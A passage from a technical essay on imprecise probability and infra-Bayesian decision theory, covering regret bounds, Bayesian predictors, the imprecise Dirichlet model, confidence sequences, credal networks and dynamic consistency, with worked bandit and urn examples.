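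These results also bear on the charge of pessimism. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret for every law on its list will do at least about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees. In the two-armed example, the broad law guarantees only 0.4 per round. Suppose the list also contains a narrow law under which arm 1 always pays with probability 0.7. If the narrow law is true, an agent with low regret must eventually average close to 0.7, whereas an agent applying maximin to the broad law alone would stay on arm 2.

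However, the algorithms in Appel and Kosoy are not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a learner that runs in time polynomial in T and the size of the problem. In this case, actions are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is a linear function of both, and each law is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The set of solutions to these equations must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball. Regret again grows like √T up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better than √T, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the problem.

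In a simpler version of the algorithm, the learner keeps a list of average outcomes it considers possible for each action, beginning with very few. It chooses the action whose worst listed outcome is best and repeats it for a block of n rounds, so that most of the noise averages out. If the average outcome was on the list, the reward was nearly as good as the learner expected. If it wasn't on the list, the learner extends the list to include it.

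The lists for all the actions together form an ellipsoid. Each extension increases its volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of extensions is only logarithmic in n. The learner may never discover some outcomes the law allows, but this does no harm if the adversary never uses them. With blocks of T^(2/3) rounds, regret grows like T^(2/3), or roughly 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. GPT-6 Astra, working from the notes of Kosoy and Pathak, improved this to √T, or roughly 1,000. The improved algorithm ends a block early if the average outcome is far from what the learner expected.

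Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all distributions over a finite list of outcomes. An efficient learner would then also solve many problems that have no known efficient method. This is a serious limit because many of the laws in earlier examples are about finite lists. If the agent has only a few actions, it can avoid the difficulty by using a standard adversarial bandit algorithm, which is efficient and has regret of order √T.

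### How well a Bayesian predictor can do

A Bayesian might argue that a predictor with a broad enough prior would learn partial laws without credal sets. The best-known candidate is Ray Solomonoff's predictor. It mixes hypotheses that include every computable distribution over sequences, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

This predictor can fail to learn the copying law. Kusum describes a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who constructed a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. They chose the other bits based on the predictor's own forecasts. On this sequence, the predictor infinitely often gives the correct copy a probability below some fixed number less than 1.

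The failure depends on Solomonoff's hypotheses being allowed to give the next bit probabilities that add up to less than 1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that if we rescale the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1, it learns every deterministic rule of this kind that a program can compute. They left open whether it also learns probabilistic rules, such as copies that succeed 90% of the time.

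Kusum proves that a related predictor does learn such rules. The predictor uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the outputs of programs that may call the same oracle. When a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. This allows the predictor's hypotheses to refer to its own forecasts. Solomonoff's predictor cannot do this in general, because its forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses.

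The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the copying law, predicting every copy with certainty, and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the message bits, so the two can differ only on the copies. Since the hypothesis is part of the predictor's mixture, the probability it gives the data is at most 2^k times the predictor's, where k is the length in bits of the hypothesis's description plus a constant. This ratio at least doubles each time the predictor gives a correct copy a probability of 1/2 or less, so that can happen at most k times, whatever the message is.

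The same method works for any law with computable lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit. Kusum measures how far each forecast falls outside the bounds, squares the distances and adds them up over the infinite sequence. If the law is true, the expected total is at most k × ln 2 / 2, where k now depends on the length of the shortest program for the bounds. With k = 100, this limit is about 35, so the expected number of forecasts that miss the bounds by more than 0.1 is less than 3,500. This result is more informative than the 2017 theorem, which sets no limit on the total error but covers more kinds of laws and observations.

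So a Bayesian predictor can learn a partial law without a credal set, even when the free bits follow no computable rule. But this predictor is impractical because the reflective oracles that researchers know how to construct are at best limit computable. This means that a program can produce approximations that converge to an oracle's answers, but there is no general way to compute how close they are at any point.

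The predictor also gives a definite probability to every message bit. Kusum shows that these probabilities have some value, because the forecasts are calibrated in the long run on any sequence. For example, if infinitely many forecasts are close to 0.7, about 70% of the corresponding bits will be 1s. Suppose a sender always picks the message bit that the predictor considers less likely. If infinitely many of the forecasts for message bits were between 0.6 and 0.9, all of those bits would be 0s, which would violate calibration. The sender can therefore keep the predictor from predicting the message, but cannot make it give such confident wrong forecasts forever. Calibration only concerns long-run averages, so it gives an agent no guarantee about a bet on any particular message bit.

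## Estimating the numbers inside a partial law

The noisy copying law required each copy to succeed with probability at least 0.9. An agent may know that a transmitter sends every bit twice but not how often the channel corrupts the second one. The agent can then use what it knows about the transmitter to set the form of the law, and estimate the lower bound on the success probability from past copies.

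### A copying law with unknown reliability

Suppose 45 of the first 50 copies succeed. If the agent records each copy as a success or a failure and uses the IDM with s = 2, the probability that the next copy succeeds runs from 45/52 to 47/52, or 0.865 to 0.904. The message bits stay free. Before the next pair arrives, the agent's prices for tickets that pay 1 are:

| The ticket pays if | Buying price | Selling price |
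|---|---|---|
| the copy matches the message bit | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| the message bit is a 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the copy is a 1 | 0.096 | 0.904 |

The agent needs both the law and the data. If it only counted 1s, it would miss the copying, and without the data, the success probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

The agent should not, however, write 0.865 and 0.904 into the law as permanent bounds. If every copy must succeed with probability at least 0.865, the upper probability that fewer than 85% of the next 10,000 copies succeed is less than one in 100,000. Under the IDM it is about 0.34, because the interval applies only to the next copy and the first 50 may have been lucky.

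### What justifies using the count

The IDM treats successes and failures as exchangeable, and here that has to hold for every possible message. It fails for a channel that always copies a 0 correctly but copies a 1 correctly with probability 0.8. If the message bits are 0 and then 1, a success followed by a failure has probability 0.2, but a failure followed by a success is impossible. With equal numbers of 0s and 1s, about 45 of 50 copies will succeed. If the sender then sends only 1s, the success probability drops to 0.8, which is outside the agent's interval.

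Without exchangeability, the agent can still bound the average success probability. Let Yᵢ be 1 if copy i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let pᵢ be its probability of success given everything that came before, including the message bit. Then Yᵢ − pᵢ has an expected value of zero given the past, so by Hoeffding's lemma, the expected value of exp(λ(Yᵢ − pᵢ)) is at most exp(λ²/8) for any positive λ.

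We can turn this into another series of imaginary bets. They start with a wealth of 1, and each copy multiplies it by

exp(λ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) − λ²/8).

The expected multiplier is at most 1, whatever the message is and however the probabilities vary. The agent doesn't know the pᵢ and cannot calculate its wealth, but by Ville's inequality the wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. Let d be the observed frequency of success minus the average of the pᵢ. After n copies, the wealth is exp(n(λd − λ²/8)), so with probability at least 95%,

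d < ln(20)/(nλ) + λ/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8 ln(20)/n), where it equals √(ln(20)/(2n)). For 50 copies this is 0.173. With 95% confidence, the average success probability over those copies was therefore at least 0.9 − 0.173, or about 0.73. If the agent knew that the copies were independent and equally reliable, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound would give about 0.80. Part of the difference arises because Hoeffding's lemma allows for outcomes that vary more than those of copies that succeed nine times in ten.

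*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes this approach for averages of conditional expectations and notes that it requires neither independence nor a common mean. The approach also lets an agent check its bound after every observation. With λ fixed at 0.692, the best value for 50 copies, the inequality for d holds at all sample sizes at once with probability 95%. The margin is still 0.173 at 50 copies, but at 1,000 it is 0.091, compared with 0.039 for an agent who had planned to check once at 1,000. Changing λ as data arrive narrows this gap. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) gives bounds of this kind for any outcomes between 0 and 1, with almost no assumptions about how their conditional means vary.

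All these bounds describe copies that have already happened. The average over the first 50 could be 0.9 while the next copy is certain to fail. To price a ticket on the next copy, the agent needs an assumption that connects that copy to the earlier ones, such as exchangeability.

### Averages and extremes

A success rate of 0.9 fits both a channel that always succeeds with probability 0.9 and one that alternates between 0.8 and 1.0. A law that applies after every history must use the channel's lowest success probability, which is 0.9 for the first channel and 0.8 for the second.

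In the alternating case, the agent might notice the pattern. But suppose a fair coin chooses between 0.8 and 1.0 before each copy, and the agent never sees the coin. The successes then have the same distribution as under a constant 0.9, so no amount of data about them can distinguish the two channels. A bookmaker who sees the coin could still exploit the difference by offering tickets at 0.85 only on the 0.8 copies. An agent with a buying price of 0.865 would accept and lose 0.05 per ticket on average.

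Data can show that a proposed minimum is too high. If 450 of 500 copies succeed, the same argument in the other direction shows with 95% confidence that the average success probability was at most 0.955. The minimum cannot be above the average, so this result is evidence against a law that guarantees at least 0.96. But no record of this kind can establish a positive minimum, because 450 copies may have been certain to succeed and the other 50 certain to fail.

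*Empirical Interpretation of Imprecise Probabilities* (Cattaneo, 2017) studies this problem using draws from a sequence of bags that may contain different proportions of black marbles. It proves that an observer can reliably estimate the smallest and largest proportions used so far only if the observer already knows that every bag has the same proportion. Estimating the interval within which the proportions may vary is almost as hard, because it is possible only if the candidate intervals do not overlap.

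Some builders do have such a list of candidates. Suppose a factory makes one type of channel whose reliability varies between 0.5 and 0.7 and another whose reliability varies between 0.8 and 1.0. If the agent sees 45 or more successes in 50 copies, it can be fairly confident that it has the second type, because the first type would produce that many with a probability of at most exp(−4), or about 2%. The bounds 0.8 and 1.0 still come from the factory's specifications, and the data only select between the two types. If a third type had a constant reliability of 0.9, the agent could not rule it out.

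### Looking at selected copies

An agent can look for hidden variation by calculating frequencies separately for selected copies. Richard von Mises used selection rules, which pick out part of a sequence, to define randomness. In a random sequence, no rule on a given list changes the long-run frequency. In the alternating channel, the rules "odd-numbered copies" and "even-numbered copies" give frequencies near 0.8 and 1.0. A rule can also select copies by their message bit, which would reveal the channel that corrupts only 1s.

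The agent must choose its rules before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise it could select the five failures and report a success rate of zero. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, restate a bound by Fierens, Rêgo and Fine for a list of K rules. For successes and failures, the probability that any rule selecting at least m of n copies gives a frequency that differs by r or more from the average probability on those copies is at most

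4K × exp(−r²m²/(2n)).

With two rules that each select half the copies, an error below 0.1 at the 95% level requires about 4,060 copies, which would be enough to distinguish 0.8 from 1.0. A thousand such rules would require about 9,030, so the number of copies needed grows slowly with the number of rules. The bound is conservative for rules that depend only on a copy's position. If the successes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 440 copies for the two rules.

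The closed convex hull of the selected frequencies is an estimate of the credal set. Fröhlich and Williamson explain that, with enough data, this estimate lies approximately inside the true set but may miss part of it, because the variation may follow a pattern that no rule on the list detects. If a hidden coin determines the variation, there is no pattern to detect. The estimate is therefore too narrow to guarantee a worst case unless the builder has reason to think the rules cover every relevant source of variation.

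*On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models* (2022) uses selection rules to define when an infinite sequence fits a system of interval forecasts. The long-run frequencies must stay within the forecast bounds along every infinite subsequence that a rule selects. If the forecasts are 0.8 to 1 for a successful copy and 0 to 1 for a message bit, this condition restricts how often copying succeeds but allows any message. This is a frequency version of a partial law, but only an infinite sequence could conclusively meet or violate it.

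### Frequencies that never settle

So far the overall frequency has approached a limit, but it need not. Fröhlich and Williamson describe an example with two coins whose chances of heads are 1/3 and 2/3. Someone tosses the first coin for tosses 4 and 5, the second for 6 and 7, the first for 8 to 11, the second for 12 to 15, and so on, doubling the block length after every two blocks. The frequency of heads keeps moving between 4/9 and 1/2. Every value in that interval is a limit point, meaning that the frequency comes arbitrarily close to it infinitely often.

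Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, build a credal set from all the limit points of a sequence's relative frequencies. The upper expectation of a bet is the largest value to which its average payoff keeps returning, and the lower expectation is the smallest. Conversely, they prove that for finitely many outcomes, any lower and upper expectations that come from a credal set also come from the limit points of some sequence's relative frequencies.

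This construction can separate the regular part of a copying law from the free part. Suppose each copy succeeds independently with probability 0.9, and the sender transmits one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on. The frequency of 1s in the message keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3, while the frequency of matches converges to 0.9. The set built from the limit points therefore gives a match a probability of exactly 0.9 and a message bit of 1 a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. Conditioning every member of the set on a message bit of 1 leaves the probability of a match at 0.9. Fröhlich and colleagues show more generally that conditioning every member on an event gives the same bounds as calculating frequencies only on the trials where the event occurred, provided the event's lower probability is positive.

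Kosoy has suggested that infra-Bayesianism handles non-converging frequencies by replacing the limit with the convex hull of all limit points. Kosoy's reason is that real experiments are never truly identical, so a long series of similar ones need not have a limiting frequency. The suggestion explains how a frequentist could interpret a credal set, but the limit points do not give the same set as a partial law. The copying law allows any probability from 0 to 1 for the next message bit, while the limit points in the example run only from 1/3 to 2/3. Limit points describe long-run averages and can be a poor guide to single bets. In the example with two coins, someone who knows which coin comes next could win without limit from an agent who prices each toss using the interval from 4/9 to 1/2.

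Finding the limit points is also a problem. Cattaneo objects that no finite part of a sequence has any connection with its limits, and Fröhlich and colleagues accept that their theory needs assumptions about selection rules before it applies to finite data. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, proposed estimating an interval of chances from the fluctuations of relative frequencies. They estimate the lower end as the smallest frequency seen after an initial stretch, whose length grows with the data. After a million tosses of the two coins, an agent might ignore the first thousand. The average chance of heads returns to about 4/9 ten times after that, so the estimate would be close to 4/9.

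The estimator works here because the frequency swings at a steady pace on a doubling scale. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* proves that, however the agent chooses the initial stretch, some sequences change so slowly that the estimate never settles. Walley and Fine's guarantee is weak. As *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) states it, the lower probability that the estimate is wrong becomes negligible compared with the lower probability that it is right. Both lower probabilities may approach zero, so the agent cannot conclude that the estimate is probably right.

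Arithmetic also limits how many swings an agent can see. After 80 successes in 100 copies, raising the frequency to 0.9 takes at least 100 more copies, even if all of them succeed. Returning to 0.8 then increases the total by at least one eighth. Each full swing therefore multiplies the number of copies by at least 2.25, and ten swings multiply it by more than 3,000. Fierens and Fine (2001), in *Towards a Frequentist Interpretation of Sets of Measures*, derive this exponential growth in general. Their early method discarded the start of the path that the relative frequencies followed and estimated the set by the convex hull of the rest. By 2003, they had turned to subsequences chosen by computable rules, which can reveal variation even when the overall frequency is stable.

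### Transition sets estimated from counts

If an agent knows which conditions affect the outcome, it can make a separate estimate for each. Suppose the 50 message bits were 25 0s, all copied correctly, and 25 1s, of which 20 were copied correctly. With s = 2, the IDM gives a success probability of 0.926 to 1 after a 0 and 0.741 to 0.815 after a 1. Before the message bit arrives, a ticket on a match has a buying price of 0.741 and a selling price of 1. This range is much wider than 0.865 to 0.904, but it remains valid if the sender switches to sending only 1s.

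A credal network extends this method to many variables. A graph shows which variables directly affect which others, and each variable has a credal set for every combination of values of its direct causes. Rocchi and colleagues take the graph as given and apply the IDM to the counts for each combination. If a combination never occurred, its probabilities get the interval from 0 to 1, as in the free part of a partial law, but here later data can narrow the interval.

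The network relies on three assumptions. Observations with the same parent values must be exchangeable, as the IDM requires for each count. The sets must be separately specified, meaning that choosing a distribution from one set does not restrict the choice from any other. The graph's conditional independences must hold in every product of one distribution from each set. The network's credal set, called its strong extension, is the convex hull of these products.

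Rocchi and colleagues prove that, for large samples, publishing the credal network protects the privacy of the people in the data at least as well as publishing the single fitted network. In their simulated attacks, privacy sometimes seemed to improve by more than the theorem guarantees. These results do not show whether the intervals lead to good decisions.

If the variables form a chain of states over time, the network is an imprecise Markov chain with estimated transition sets. Adding a choice of action in each state gives a robust Markov decision process. It has a separate transition set for each pair of state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. Because choosing the worst distribution for one pair does not restrict the choice for the others, the agent can work backwards from the last step, as the conservation group did with its tigers.

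Suppose the group had estimated the probability of extinction without management from 98 unmanaged years, 14 of which ended in extinction. With s = 2, the interval is 0.14 to 0.16. As before, survival for two years is worth 100, management costs 12 a year, and managed tigers die out with probability 0.06. In the second year, doing nothing is worth 84 in the worst case and managing is worth 82. Working backwards, the group chooses to do nothing in both years, with a lower expected utility of 70.6.

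That figure is unsafe because the 98 years mixed good and poor habitat conditions. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average extinction rate, while the original interval from 0.08 to 0.2 reflects how the rate varies with connectivity. If the habitats are poorly connected in both years and the extinction probability is 0.2, doing nothing twice has an expected utility of only 64.

The group could instead sort its records by connectivity. Suppose 4 of 49 well-connected years and 10 of 49 poorly connected years ended in extinction. The IDM gives an extinction probability of 0.078 to 0.118 for good connectivity and 0.196 to 0.235 for poor. If the group still treats future connectivity as free, it takes the hull of both intervals, 0.078 to 0.235. Doing nothing in the second year is now worth 76.5 in the worst case, so the group manages. In the first year, managing is worth 65.1 and doing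 nothing 62.7, so the group manages then too.

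## What each construction commits an agent to

The conservation group reached different plans for its tigers depending on whether it averaged over habitat connectivity or treated it as free. An interval's width does not show which of these a builder has done. Two agents can hold the same interval today and behave very differently after more data or a change in the source. The four constructions compare as follows:

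| | IDM | Contamination class | Confidence region | Partial law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distribution belongs if | some Dirichlet prior of strength s leads to it, given the counts | it gives the best estimate a weight of at least 1 − ε | the data fit it well enough, by a chosen standard | it obeys the law |
| Assumption about sampling | the order of outcomes carries no information, and the record has no errors | departures from the estimate have a total weight of at most ε | a stated sampling model, often independent draws | only the law itself; the free part may react to the agent |
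| Guarantee | the interval closes in on the true chance in the long run | lower expectations hold if the true distribution is within ε of the estimate | lower expectations hold in at least 95% of samples | lower expectations hold if the law is true, whatever the free part does |
| Evidence against it | patterns in the order of outcomes, which need a separate test | an outcome that occurs much less often than 1 − ε times its estimated probability | failures of the sampling model, which need a separate test | a forbidden outcome, or a record that is very improbable under every member |
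| Effect of more data | the width shrinks like 1/N | the width stays the same if ε is fixed | the width shrinks like 1/√N | the set stays the same, but the agent may reject the law or learn a narrower one |

For a contamination class or a partial law, the guarantee depends on the true distribution being in the set. A confidence region also comes with a coverage rate, which is how often regions built this way contain the true distribution, provided that the sampling model is right.

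The IDM offers neither at any given sample size, so the agent's true expected gains can easily fall below its lower expectations.

### A ticket after 300 symbols

In the three-symbol example, three builders arrived for unrelated reasons at the same credal set, in which each symbol's probability is between 0.2 and 0.6. They agree about the next symbol. Suppose the source then continues until it has produced 180 As, 60 Bs and 60 Cs, including the three symbols that the IDM builder started with.

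With s = 2, the IDM now gives A a probability between 180/302 and 182/302, or 0.596 to 0.603. The builder who relies on the sensor's noise still has an interval of 0.2 to 0.6. The sensor reports a random symbol 60% of the time, so a rate of 0.6 for A means that the true state has almost always been A. But the law allows the process to leave that state tomorrow, and A's rate would then drop to 0.2.

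A ticket that pays 1 if the next symbol is A costs 0.50. The table includes two other ways of using the same 300 symbols. One is the 95% confidence region based on L1 distance, and the other keeps ε at 0.4 but moves the best estimate to the observed frequencies. These figures follow from the definitions, not from a published source.

| Construction | Probability of A | At a price of 0.50 | Average loss if A's rate drops to 0.2 |
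|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, s = 2 | 0.596 to 0.603 | buys | about 29 |
| 95% region, L1 distance | 0.511 to 0.689 | buys | about 3 |
| Contamination of the observed frequencies, ε = 0.4 | 0.36 to 0.76 | declines | 0 |
| Sensor law alone | 0.2 to 0.6 | declines | 0 |

If A's rate stays at 0.6, the buyers earn about 10 per 100 tickets, and the agents that decline earn nothing however long this continues.

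If the rate drops to 0.2, each ticket loses 0.30 on average. After k more symbols, the IDM's lower probability of A is about (180 + 0.2k)/(302 + k), which falls to 0.50 when k is about 97. So the IDM agent buys about 97 more tickets and loses about 29. The confidence-region agent stops after about 10, but only because its lower probability was already barely above 0.50. It would also be more likely to stop after a run of bad luck, even if the source had not changed.

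The IDM agent's loss grows with the length of the record but does not depend on how far the rate falls. If the rate fell to 0.4 instead, the agent would lose only 0.10 per ticket but would buy about 290 tickets, and again lose 29. After 3,000 symbols with the same frequencies, the loss would be about 299, because new data take longer to outweigh a longer record. An agent that had been buying from early on would have earned about as much before the change as it loses afterwards, so a single change would leave it roughly even.

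The sensor law also allows a process that reacts to the agent. Suppose the true state is A whenever the agent declines to buy and something else whenever it buys. The IDM's lower probability then stays near 0.50, and the agent buys about a quarter of the time and loses about 7.5 per 100 symbols indefinitely.

Few sources are this hostile, but ordinary change is common. Caprio and colleagues begin by observing that the data distribution often varies once people put a trained model to use. The agent cannot tell from three hundred symbols whether this source will change. The IDM agent profits by assuming that the future resembles the record, and the agent with the law gives up that profit because it has assumed only what it knows about the sensor. With the sensor law alone, the second agent never buys tickets, but it could buy them and limit its losses if it also held a narrower law under which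 A stays common.

### A bandit with a hidden trap

Aryal and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in simulations. Their agents chose repeatedly between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which was which. Each run took place in either a safe world, where the arms had no other effects, or a risky one, where the agent also had a small probability of losing 1,000 on each pull of the better-paying arm.

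The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid more, so it could learn this from experience. It assigned no probability to being in a risky world, and judged each arm by the worse of the two cases. The Bayesian agents had the same prior over the arms but also gave risky worlds a definite probability. With regret measured against the best policy for the true world, the results for agents that always chose the arm with the highest current value were:

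| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This extra exploration hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

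The figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. That arm would then be worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull on average, versus 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of it would add 9.6 to regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in mostly risky worlds corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. The misinformed Bayesian's median corresponds to about 63 pulls, as we would expect from an agent that keeps pulling that arm until the first catastrophe.

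In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It had learned which arm gave the higher reward and avoided that arm because it would be the trap in a risky world. The worse arm behaves identically in both kinds of world, so the agent's caution kept it from finding out that its world was safe.

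A Bayesian could have done equally well in the risky worlds without an accurate prior. Once it knows which arm has the higher reward, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10q, where q is its probability of a risky world. This is below 0.3 whenever q is above 4%. A Bayesian who began at 50% would have avoided the trap just as the infra-Bayesian agent did, and would have lost as much reward in the safe worlds. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, point out that worst-case choices often coincide with the best choices under some maximum-entropy prior, meaning a prior that is as spread out as the known constraints allow. The regret of 609.6 shows the danger of being confidently wrong, but it doesn't show that the infra-Bayesian agent has a general advantage over Bayesian agents.

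Leaving the question open protected the agent from a wrong answer, but whether this is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. Here the agent gives up 0.4 per pull in safe worlds to save 9.6 per pull in risky ones. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 50 instead of 1,000, the trapped arm would be worth 0.2 per pull in risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent would still avoid it, giving up 0.4 in safe worlds to save only 0.1 in risky ones. An agent that assigns no probability to risky worlds cannot take this difference into account.

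The builder must also decide which question to leave open. In the test where an unknown mechanism reset both arms every round, Aryal and colleagues left the payout rates open, and the agent learned nothing from its rewards. In the trap experiment, they left open only whether the world was risky, and the agent learned which arm paid more.

### Facts, caution and guarantees

These examples leave open what a set should represent, since a builder could include a distribution either because the facts allow it or because it makes the agent suitably careful. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pressed Kosoy on this point after summarising infra-Bayesianism for the Alignment Newsletter. Shah had come to understand the theory through Filan's 2021 interview with Kosoy but found the worst-case rule odd. The obvious defence was that the rule expresses risk aversion, but risk-averse people do not literally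 assume the worst.

Kosoy defended the rule on the basis of its guarantees. If the hypotheses are learnable, a sufficiently patient agent can do at least as well as any true hypothesis guarantees, whereas an agent that assumed the best case would have no comparable assurance.

Shah replied that a set should also reflect reality, and that this might conflict with the right amount of caution. Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence are fair coin tosses, and another agent chooses the odd-numbered ones. We cannot model this agent exactly, but we suspect it slightly favours 1. A cautious person might place a small bet on an odd bit being 1, smaller than an expected-utility maximiser would. An agent that treats the odd bits as free would never bet on them.

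Kosoy pointed out that no credal set leads an agent to make the small bet if its utility is linear in money. Suppose the agent can stake any amount x on a 1 at even odds, and its lower probability for a 1 is p. The lower expected gain is x(2p − 1), so the agent stakes nothing if p is below 1/2 and everything it can if p is above 1/2.

The more general sets in infra-Bayesianism, whose members carry weights, can produce it. In Kosoy's example, one member is certain of a 0 and has weight 3, and the other is certain of a 1 and has weight 1. The agent has 0.50 to bet with. If it stakes x on a 1, its two weighted values are

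3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x.

The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 0.25, where both are 0.75. So the agent bets half its money.

Shah objected that this finds a set to fit the behaviour, when the facts ought to determine the set and the set ought to determine the behaviour. Kosoy answered by reading a credal set as a guarantee of a certain expected utility that applies only if the true distribution is in the set. A weighted set gives a guarantee that varies with the true distribution.

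In Kosoy's example, let q be the true probability of a 1. The mixture of the two members that matches q has a total weight of 3/(1 + 2q), and dividing 0.75 by this weight gives the agent's guaranteed expected value, 0.25 + 0.5q. This is 0.25 if the bit is always 0, 0.50 if it is a fair coin toss, and 0.75 if it is always 1. The agent has chosen to do better in the cases it suspects and worse in the others, without claiming that any of them is true.

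This explains what a weighted set means but not where the weights come from. With weights of 2 and 1, the agent would have staked a sixth instead of a quarter, and a vague suspicion about the other agent gives no reason to prefer either pair. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee one might want from a policy can take this form. That makes the framework very flexible, but it also supports Shah's worry, since a builder could choose a set just because it encodes the guarantee they want.

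Ordinary credal sets are easier to tie to facts. In the 2022 interview, Filan considered free bits that turn out to be 1 a third of the time. A forecaster who had assumed those bits were fair coin tosses would be wrong, but the set of all distributions over them would still contain the true one. The copying law has a sharp boundary, and Grünwald and Halpern defend such boundaries on similar grounds, since an agent sometimes knows that a probability is exactly zero.

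The constructions that start from data are harder to classify. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes Walley's view that probability models should be imprecise when there is little evidence, to reflect the lack of information. The counts in the IDM are evidence, but s is a choice about how quickly to learn from them. A confidence level is also a choice. If ε comes from an audited error rate, it is a fact about the records, but an ε of 10/19 chosen to limit false rejections reflects only caution.

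It seems better to keep facts and suspicions separate where possible. Appel suggested handling Shah's example by adding a hypothesis under which the odd bits are partly predictable, much like the narrower law about message bits. The agent would still stake everything or nothing on any single bet, but its exposure over many bets would be limited, and the builder would not have to invent weights to produce a particular stake.

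### Two ways to update

An observation can also lead an agent to prefer departing from its earlier plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show this with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow. The agent's credal set puts the probability of red between 1/4 and 5/12, and the probabilities of red and yellow sum to 2/3.

Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 if the bet is right.

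If an agent plans before the draw to bet on red, it wins if the ball is red or yellow, so its probability of winning is exactly 2/3. If it plans to bet on black, it wins unless the ball is red, so its probability of winning is at least 7/12. A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on red.

Suppose the agent is told that the ball is not yellow, and it conditions every distribution in its set on this. The probability of black now ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, and that of red from 3/7 to 5/9. Black has the higher minimum probability, so the agent switches to black. This reverses its earlier plan, which had already accounted for this announcement.

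Before any rescaling, the infra-Bayesian rule adds its constant for the outcome that did not occur, in this case the probability of yellow times its payment of 1. If the probability of red is r, the two bets are worth

r + (2/3 − r) = 2/3 for red, and 1/3 + (2/3 − r) = 1 − r for black.

The worst case for black is 7/12, so the agent stays with red. Rescaling afterwards does not change the order of the bets:

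| | Lower value of red | Lower value of black | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan before the draw | 0.667 | 0.583 | red |
| Conditioning each distribution | 0.429 | 0.444 | black |
| Infra-Bayesian rule, before rescaling | 0.667 | 0.583 | red |

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa give this kind of consistency as their reason for adding a constant to each distribution. The extra bookkeeping can be modest. Aryal and colleagues note that the unscaled update is linear, so it maps the corners of a set to corners and never creates new ones. For the urn, the agent only has to track r = 1/4 and r = 5/12.

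The agent does have to remember what the other outcome would have paid. If yellow had paid nothing, the best plan would have been black, because its lower probability is 1/3 and red's is 1/4. After the announcement, the agent faces the same bets with the same information about the ball, whatever yellow would have paid. An agent whose rule depends only on the remaining colours therefore cannot follow the best plan in both cases.

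One such rule, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. In the urn example, only r = 5/12 remains, and the agent bets on red. That bet matches the plan when yellow pays 1 but reverses it when yellow pays nothing. Hanany and Klibanoff's own rules avoid both reversals by conditioning only part of the set, chosen to fit the plan. When yellow pays 1, for example, they keep the distributions that give black a probability between 4/9 and 1/2.

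Economists use "consequentialism" for the principle that past alternatives should not matter, and "dynamic consistency" for the principle that an agent should carry out its plans. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) explains that agents who dislike unknown probabilities must generally give up one of these principles. In its experiment with a three-colour urn, most such people violated at least one.

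### When conditioning is safe

Grünwald and Halpern trace the reversal to when an imaginary bookmaker chooses the distribution. If the bookmaker has to choose before the draw, the agent should keep to its plan. If the bookmaker can choose after hearing whether the ball is yellow, the agent should condition every distribution and bet on black. Each choice is correct in its own game, but the urn's contents do not change after the draw, so keeping to the plan suits the urn better.

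The two games have the same solution if the set is rectangular, meaning that any member's probabilities for the observation can be combined with conditional probabilities from any members for what follows. The set was rectangular when the conservation group worked backwards from the second year. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the choices an agent makes by conditioning a rectangular set are also best by the standard of its original plan.

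A partial law that sets bounds after every history has this property, so an agent with a single law of this kind won't reverse its plans when it conditions.

The IDM's set of priors is not rectangular. Suppose an agent has no data and uses s = 2 for a bag of red and black marbles. It will receive 1 if the first marble is black. If the first is red, it may buy a ticket on a second red for 0.40. After a red, the conditional lower probability of a second red is 1/3, so the agent declines.

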